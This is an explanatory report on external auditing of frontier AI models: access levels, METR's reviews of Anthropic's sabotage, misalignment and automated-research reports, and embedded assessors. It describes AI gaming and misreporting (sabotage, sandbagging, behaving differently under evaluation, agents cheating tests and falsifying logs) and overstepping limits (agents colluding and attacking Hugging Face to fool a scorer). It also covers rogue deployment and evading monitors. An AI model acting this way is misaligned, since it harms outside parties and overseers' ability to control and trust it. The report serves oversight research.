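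Black-box tests can work well if the model doesn't try to hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it. A researcher at the company, using an automated auditor, distinguished them from two harmless models within two hours. The automated auditor's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur, and the researcher found the evidence against the other two by reading individual transcripts. An outside assessor who received only the report and scores would probably have missed those two.

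Some flaws are also easier to find than others. In an experiment with planted medical biases, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that an AI auditor detected bias about race most often and bias about age least often. When the auditor used black-box tools, its success correlated with how often the model put its bias into words (a correlation of 0.79). A clean audit may therefore be weaker evidence that a model has no age bias than that it has no racial bias.

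### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues made the general case for deeper access in 2024, before any of these games were run. A model can receive a practically unlimited number of inputs, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Black-box testing can therefore prove that a model has problems, but a search that finds no bad answers provides little evidence that none exist.

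With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use this to search for failures. She can also retrain the model, which can bring back dangerous abilities that safety training only suppressed. An auditor may also find evidence that a problem is absent. For example, if nothing in a chatbot's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence that it doesn't pander to its users' politics than many even-handed answers would be.

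Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see the training data and the company's methods, which can show auditors where to look. Google, by contrast, asserted while lobbying the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than access to its source code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box testing more moderately, on the grounds that it works on any kind of model and carries less risk of leaks.

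Later experiments most clearly support Casper and colleagues on the value of access to training data and of retraining the model. The evidence is more mixed on the value of reading a model's internal activity. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools beat every white-box tool. In the sandbagging game, measurements of internal activity correctly identified one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms. Access makes better methods possible, but auditors still need to know how to use them.

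Information about how companies use a model can improve even a black-box test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. Their measure of how convincingly the tests resembled real work rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tests did not find significantly more or less cheating, but a model has less reason to behave differently if it can't tell that it is being tested.

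### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time available. It proposes three access levels and relates them to the EU's wording on "appropriate" access.

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | When it might suit |
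|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, which can include the model's written reasoning and a version without refusals | The model's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box, with word probabilities, some internal activity and retraining on the assessor's data | Testing methods, filter settings and the share of training data with dangerous uses | A large increase in ability |
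| AL3 | White-box, with full internal access, freer retraining and direct tests of the filters | Full internal test reports and controlled searches of the training data | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Access labels are not entirely standard. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary retraining as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. An audit report should therefore list what the assessor was able to do.

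Each kind of access can help auditors find dangers they would otherwise miss. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who can see the model's word probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly, but only for the wordings she thinks to check.

Access can also prevent false alarms. An assessor with more time can repeat a surprising test, and one with details of the finished product can check whether its safeguards would stop a dangerous answer. But deeper access doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. The sandbagging team had internal access and still wrongly flagged every harmless model.

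Outside evaluators had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only the obvious problems, because they lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. An assessor who receives thousands of pages for a five-day review can use little of the material. Longer reviews can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

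### Protecting the provider's secrets

Providers have good reasons to be careful about giving access. Someone who copied the weights would have the model itself, and even word probabilities can reveal details of its design. An assessor who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Model versions without safeguards could help a malicious assessor or a thief plan a cyberattack. Setting up secure access also takes time from staff who may have little experience with it.

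A provider could keep the weights on its own computers and let assessors run their tests through a restricted interface. OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 this way. A fully flexible interface is harder to build because an assessor could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of results. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes over what assessors may request.

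Working on site gives assessors more freedom. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely handle confidential records under contract. Casper and colleagues argue that a provider's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaks to competitors than auditors do, since rival companies regularly try to hire them. Anthropic partly adopted this model in 2026 by giving METR staff employee-like access.

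Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret from the provider, and a government's questions about biological weapons may be dangerous in themselves. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticises many proposals for secure access because they protect only the provider.

A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read, can protect both the company and its auditor. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. Anthropic supplied the model and the institute supplied biology questions. The enclave hid the model from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, and it produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both had approved.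 After setup, the test took less than two hours.

That trial was a test run with no secrets to protect, since both the biology questions and the model, a small, older OpenAI system called GPT-2, were already public. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) called enclaves the most promising technical way to keep models and test questions private, but said it was unknown whether they could handle models with billions of parameters.

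An assessor who uses an interface or visits the provider's offices still can't be sure that the model under test is the one the public will use. Cryptography could help solve this problem. The provider would publish a digital fingerprint of the weights and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The proof would show, without revealing the weights, that a model with that fingerprint produced the answer. An assessor could then check that the tested and released models had the same fingerprint. Charnock and colleagues expect that both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs will have to become more efficient before providers can rely on them at scale.

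## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Nobody knows what reviewers of a real risk report ought to find, unlike in an auditing game, where the organisers know. Readers therefore have to judge an outside review by what the reviewers saw and how they reasoned. Five reviews by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, cover Anthropic's arguments about sabotage, misalignment and automated research between October 2025 and November 2026. METR mostly accepted Anthropic's conclusions about the level of risk but objected to the arguments for them. METR also published a separate assessment alongside the last review, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

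### The sabotage pilot

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic considered whether such a model could sabotage something important and so contribute to a later catastrophe. The report described nine ways a model could do this, such as by poisoning the training data of future models, copying itself out of the company or distorting decisions inside a government. It concluded that the risk was very low, though not negligible, for three general reasons. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

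For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples from its behavioural tests and internal evidence about the model's autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, and it interviewed key staff. METR could not publish the answers to the checklist.

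METR graded each objection by whether it threatened the report's main conclusion. One minor objection was that Anthropic had treated the ease of tricking Opus 4 as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans, although the two are largely unrelated. Another objection, about elicitation, was that Opus 4 might manage hour-long software tasks with a very expensive set-up, such as one that took a vote among a thousand attempts. METR did not think this made sabotage likely, because the cost would be impractical and the model would still be far from capable enough.

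Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would reveal any misalignment because models like it write out their reasoning before they act. METR's more serious objection was that a simple thought, such as recognising a test, might not need any written steps. The model could therefore in theory be misaligned "instinctually" without the tests revealing it. METR considered this unlikely in such a limited model and agreed that the risk was low.

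Anthropic corrected many faults during the review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. The corrections made the report better, but the public saw Anthropic's reasoning only after METR had helped to improve it.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and found that Anthropic had made small removals, marked each one where it occurred, and struck a reasonable balance between commercial secrecy and openness. Only the removed details about how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models affected METR's assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared an estimate of the increase in computing behind Opus 4. The public can't verify any of this, but at least has an outside organization's word that the redactions don't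 hide a different conclusion.

The arrangement depended on Anthropic's good faith because much of the private evidence consisted of the company's own answers. METR said at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

### Opus 4.6 and evaluation awareness

METR next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised this report too, so METR wrote one review of the version dated 11 February 2026 and another of the version dated 3 March. METR recommended the first review because it covered the report METR had originally received. Publishing both let readers see what METR had thought before Anthropic made its corrections, which they could not do with the pilot.

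The reviewers again had the unredacted report, which included five passages missing from the public version. METR (2026) also used its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete, and early results from unreleased tests. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

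METR's main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning the chance that the tests would catch a real problem. The tests place a model in invented situations to see whether it deceives people, exceeds its instructions or undermines its work. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there could be more.

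Suppose a model sabotages 1% of the tasks it believes are real and none of those it recognises as tests. Testers give it 1,000 tasks and see no sabotage. By the rule of three, they conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model recognised 900 of the tasks as tests, only the other 100 provide evidence, and the upper bound is about 3%. A model with a true rate of 1% would sabotage none of those 100 tasks about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>).

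The testers don't know that the number is 900. They can count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but that count is only a minimum because, as METR pointed out earlier, the model may not need to write down a simple thought. Running more tests doesn't solve the problem if the new ones have the same artificial features that let the model recognize the old ones.

Retraining is a partial remedy for tests of ability because it can restore skills that a model is hiding, as it did in the sandbagging experiments. Tests of behaviour lack this remedy because training a model to behave well in a test may only teach it to behave well in tests.

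METR recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and disguised misaligned reasoning. It also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Public use avoids the problem of a model recognizing that it is being tested, because the tasks are real. But it reveals only the failures that somebody notices, and it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model. It is also weaker evidence about how a model behaves inside Anthropic, where it would have the best opportunity to undermine safety research.

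By August, Anthropic listed among the limitations of its own misalignment argument that evaluation awareness might be more prevalent than it believed.

### The staff survey in the May 2026 review

In May, METR reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. The danger is that a model able to do researchers' work could advance a field, including AI itself, faster than people could put safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR received private material for this review and also drew on what it had learned in an earlier one.

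Some of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical provider, asks 20 of its engineers whether its chatbot could replace a junior researcher, and all 20 say no. Even if Larch chose them at random, the share of all its engineers who would say yes could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If Larch has a thousand engineers, that is up to 140 people, and they may well be the ones who have learned to get the most out of the chatbot.

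METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, a mistake nobody could have noticed from the final count alone. If one of Larch's 20 engineers left the question blank, Larch has 19 noes and one unknown. If that person meant yes, the upper bound would rise from 14% to about 22%. People who skip a question may also differ from those who answer it, for example because they are torn.

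The questions were also too coarse. If the only answers are yes and no, an engineer who thinks the model can do a tenth of a researcher's job gives the same answer as one who thinks it can do nine tenths. The survey would show no change until the model could do almost the whole job, which is too late for a warning. METR recommended more detailed response options, a larger sample and a different framing. Framing matters because engineers make a different judgement when asked whether a model can replace a colleague than when asked how much longer the week's work would take without it.

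People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them, and a larger sample would not fix this. If a whole workforce overestimates or underestimates its tools in the same way, surveying more of it only makes the wrong answer look more precise. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised a similar doubt about a later Anthropic model. Read literally, a fourfold gain would mean that the help was worth as much as having every technical employee work four hours in each hour, including in meetings, which Redwood Research thought very unlikely.

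METR's broadest criticism was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation. A model that can't replace any researcher might still make all of them much faster, which could also contribute to the danger. Even a perfect survey about replacement would not have measured that speedup.

### Why a true conclusion can have a bad argument

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

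These judgements are compatible because the strength of an argument depends on how different the evidence would look if the conclusion were false. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% suspicion that Larch's model is dangerous. If the model is safe, there is a 95% chance that all the engineers in the survey say no. If it is dangerous, they might still all say no 60% of the time, because few of them have tried it on hard research. After a unanimous no, the chance that the model is dangerous is

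(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%.

The survey has barely changed the assessor's estimate. If a dangerous model had only a 5% chance of passing, the same calculation would give about 0.6%. The model may be safe in either case, but only the second result gives Larch much reason to think so.

The difference becomes important with the next model, because a survey that produces reassuring answers about almost any model will also reassure the company about a dangerous one. The evidence that convinced METR also didn't exist yet when Anthropic had to decide whether to release Opus 4.6, so it can't show that the decision was well founded at the time.

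Unlike in the pilot, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions. Anthropic prepared changes to the chapter, and METR wrote an updated review that accounted for them. In it, METR still held that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and again told readers to rely on the original review.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ai.rud.is's commentary for security specialists, the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. It also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

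### A review that Anthropic could have vetoed

METR reviewed the misalignment chapter of the August report on 20 October 2026. The chapter focused on Claude Mythos 5 and a model Anthropic called "Model 2". Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that known misalignment would cause little expected harm, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all circumstances. It separately addressed misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances, relying partly on monitoring and other safeguards to limit the harm. The chapter also includes a review by Claude, which does not replace an external review.

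Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check whether its argument was coherent and whether the public version represented it fairly. They had much less evidence than the pilot's reviewers, who had interviewed staff and examined samples of test data. A reviewer who sees only the company's written argument is unlikely to discover something the company overlooked, such as the missing filters on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

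Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while the company was checking the text. They made minor changes, mostly to wording, in response to its comments.

If a company can block reviews it dislikes, the published ones are more likely to be favourable, and readers can't tell how many were blocked. Even if the company never uses its veto, reviewers who want their work published may soften it in advance. There is no sign that either happened here, and METR's openness about the veto helps readers allow for the possibility. The reviewers expected different terms for later work because they had started this work before Anthropic announced its new access agreement in October.

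### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On 5 November, METR published its review of the August chapter on automated research. By then the issue was whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR found that one of the company's leading indicators in the private version implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

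The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold of 2, an omission that only someone with both versions could have noticed. If an estimate of 1.97 has a typical error of 0.2 in either direction, there is about a 44% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would reduce that chance, but not enough to match what a reader would understand by "not yet".

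The number matters because of a capability threshold in the Anthropic policy that took effect in July. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI could plausibly be the cause. A company that is at 1.97 and still speeding up has good reason to expect to reach 2.

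METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by then. These findings are consistent because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

METR had far more access for this review than for the one in October, including the private report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redactions.

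### How fast Anthropic's research was speeding up

METR obtained that data for a separate investigation, which it published on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa notes that they worked from records and conversations and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

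METR's reviewers concluded, though not unanimously, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025 this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

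The real uncertainty is wider than that interval, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that other assumptions, such as those about the distribution of task difficulty, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

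Access to unreleased models affected the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the previous figure at about 1.7 and attributes the increase to 1.9 to the recent internal models. He argues that with only the public models, one could still maintain that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. METR could also date each model from when most employees got access, which may be well before its public release, if it is released at all.

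METR's estimate and Anthropic's threshold use different baselines, so the estimate alone does not show whether Anthropic has met the threshold. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI made much difference. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, progress at 1.9 times METR's baseline would be about 1.6 times the policy's.

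METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called this judgement substantially uncertain. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration.

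In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer was about twelvefold, which METR considered very loose evidence. Cotra shows how a speedup of that size could be consistent with overall progress only doubling.

Progress comes partly from more computing and partly from better methods. If each supplied half of earlier progress and computing keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If methods supplied two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Better methods need researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, the output of methods rises with the square root of labour. To triple it without extra computing for experiments, researchers would have to work nine times as fast.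 Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of about four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Her figure is close to the twelvefold average, but only weakly confirms it. The calculation depends on assumptions that could easily be different, and METR's research on similar surveys gives reason to distrust the poll.

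The acceleration also concerns tasks whose results are easy to grade. Bot Mutiny notes that METR was uncertain how far the acceleration extends to broader real-world abilities, and that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens with the simpler claim that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

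METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens the company supplied. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic also influenced the scope of the investigation. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing, its most important resource, between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so there is no reason to assume that the answer would have embarrassed the company, but the public lost a check on how Anthropic uses its computing.

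### What the redactions cost

METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in methods, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow the research. METR included a table of what it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

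Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. An account of what speeds up its research would help competitors, and anyone worried about the speed of AI development has reason not to want it published. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

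METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, whereas in the pilot it had judged the redactions reasonable. It told readers that they now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR says that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR not only to report the evidence honestly but also to weigh it well, and other experts can't interpret it for themselves.

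Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Legislators could then examine the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors, if they could keep it secret and find experts to interpret it.

### Anthropic's change of position

In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In early November, in its filing to sell shares to the public, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra quoted this on 6 November and argued that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though she had not seen the unredacted assessment.

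On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Under the policy, an expectation is enough. The amendment came five days after METR's publications, but Anthropic did not attribute it to them, and its private August report shows that it had been close to this view for months.

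The change may also affect future reviews. Anthropic promises a full outside review of a heavily redacted report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold. The company says it met the threshold because of what it expects from future models, so it could still argue that none of its current models is past it.

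## Outside assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR measured the speed of Anthropic's research while serving as an embedded assessor, an outsider who works inside a company with access to its records and staff. Embedded assessment of AI companies began in March 2026, and by November both Anthropic and OpenAI had schemes for it. The schemes differ in how much the assessors can see and how much they can tell the public.

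### Why testing finished models was not enough

Outside assessors first tested models shortly before release, on the companies' terms. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a forum post, METR asked people not to say that it had "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and had too little access to test the models properly. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect their release.

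The terms have since improved, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outsiders still test models over a remote connection. A remote test may show that a model can hide what it is doing, but not whether the company's own monitoring would catch it, because the assessor has no access to the monitoring system.

A test before release may also come too late. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before the public gets them, according to *Updates*, its list of publications. Companies now use their own models heavily for internal work. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that Google told METR its staff used AI in "almost all work that involves writing code". AI agents often had permissions comparable to human employees', and METR knew of no company with strict rules for human oversight of the agents'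 actions.

In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors its AI agents. The exercise, which an Anthropic employee had suggested, uncovered several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Charnock and colleagues call it the first embedded assessment of a leading AI company.

Embedding can also reduce the company's risk of leaks, since assessors can read sensitive material on its premises and leave it there. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

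### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, was a broader attempt to examine companies' internal use of AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw written reasoning. Each also supplied confidential information about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing. METR assessed the companies as they stood between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not they were about to release anything.

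METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although they had that right for some of METR's earlier work. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments.

METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It grouped its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. The evidence on motive included 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived the people in charge of them, or both. On METR's hardest tests, 16% of the successful runs involved cheating.

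METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very robust against a company's efforts to stop them. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Unusually, any of the companies could withdraw without the public knowing, until it approved the release of its information. A company that received a damning private report could have left, and readers would have seen a report on the other three. There is no sign that any company did this, but the option makes findings about the companies that stayed less reassuring.

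Companies could also remove or anonymise their own confidential information. METR told readers about these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which someone deciding whose products to trust would have wanted.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

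Two months later, agents at OpenAI did something close to what METR had described. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which were probably impossible to solve as intended. Agents given impossible problems looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began leaving one another messages, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

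*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how slowly OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible for the attack. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, and it publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. It later admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. One of these may have been an outage that the agents caused in an internal system on 4 July, after which OpenAI paused several tests, then let them restart on 7 July.

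Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agents also compromised login details on four other platforms. Hugging Face had no part in the test that harmed it, but it had its own records and engineers, which a private person whose data leaked in such an attack would not have. It published a technical account four weeks before OpenAI did.

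Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by its own models the same month, and agreed in September to an outside inquiry.

### Investigating what the agents did

On 28 July METR proposed a framework for investigating incidents like these. Under the framework, investigators first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were running, how the agents reasoned, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They also consider whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They then look for the cause, such as a stage of training that rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned remedies would address it.

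The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough work, they would also need experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The day after publishing the framework, METR agreed to investigate the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI on much narrower terms. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises to produce METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the dates they could examine. They agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had requested on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour.

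METR's assessment did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR could therefore explain what the agents had done but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them, which is at least as important to anyone the next incident might affect.

The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not look through OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data, but OpenAI provided it readily, and nine of its researchers spoke to them in some depth.

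The first data was too limited. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That search was likely to miss agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. METR pointed out the limitations in its draft reports, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records from a broader search, some of which the team already had.

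METR then checked whether this larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looking for the record of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the agents' records, but comparing the two would still tend to reveal a gap in either.

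The amount of material was a harder problem. To read about 1,300 records in six days, three people would each have had to finish more than 70 a day, and many of the records ran to millions of tokens. The team left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that about 5% of the attackers had also run on. The reading agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, and METR could not rule out that these agents had lied. Some of the evidence was also unreliable because the attacking agents had experimented with falsifying their own records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

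Despite these problems, the investigation corrected the usual explanation of the attack. It found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts said they had broken in to steal the test's answers, but they had worked out how to produce those within hours of finding one another. They feared that the scorer would detect their cheating, although, as far as METR understood, OpenAI had never switched on that check. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the motive for the attack.

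OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR had put more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only thirty verbatim, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR did not see OpenAI's own 37-page report before publication and did not check its claims. Forlini noticed that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR did not reproduce them in full either, but reported that OpenAI had clearly told the agents to use only the intended method.

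### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

These visits were short and each had a single purpose. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a more permanent arrangement, and on 15 October the company began giving a METR team what it called employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's access to internal tools and systems nearly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

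*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face too.

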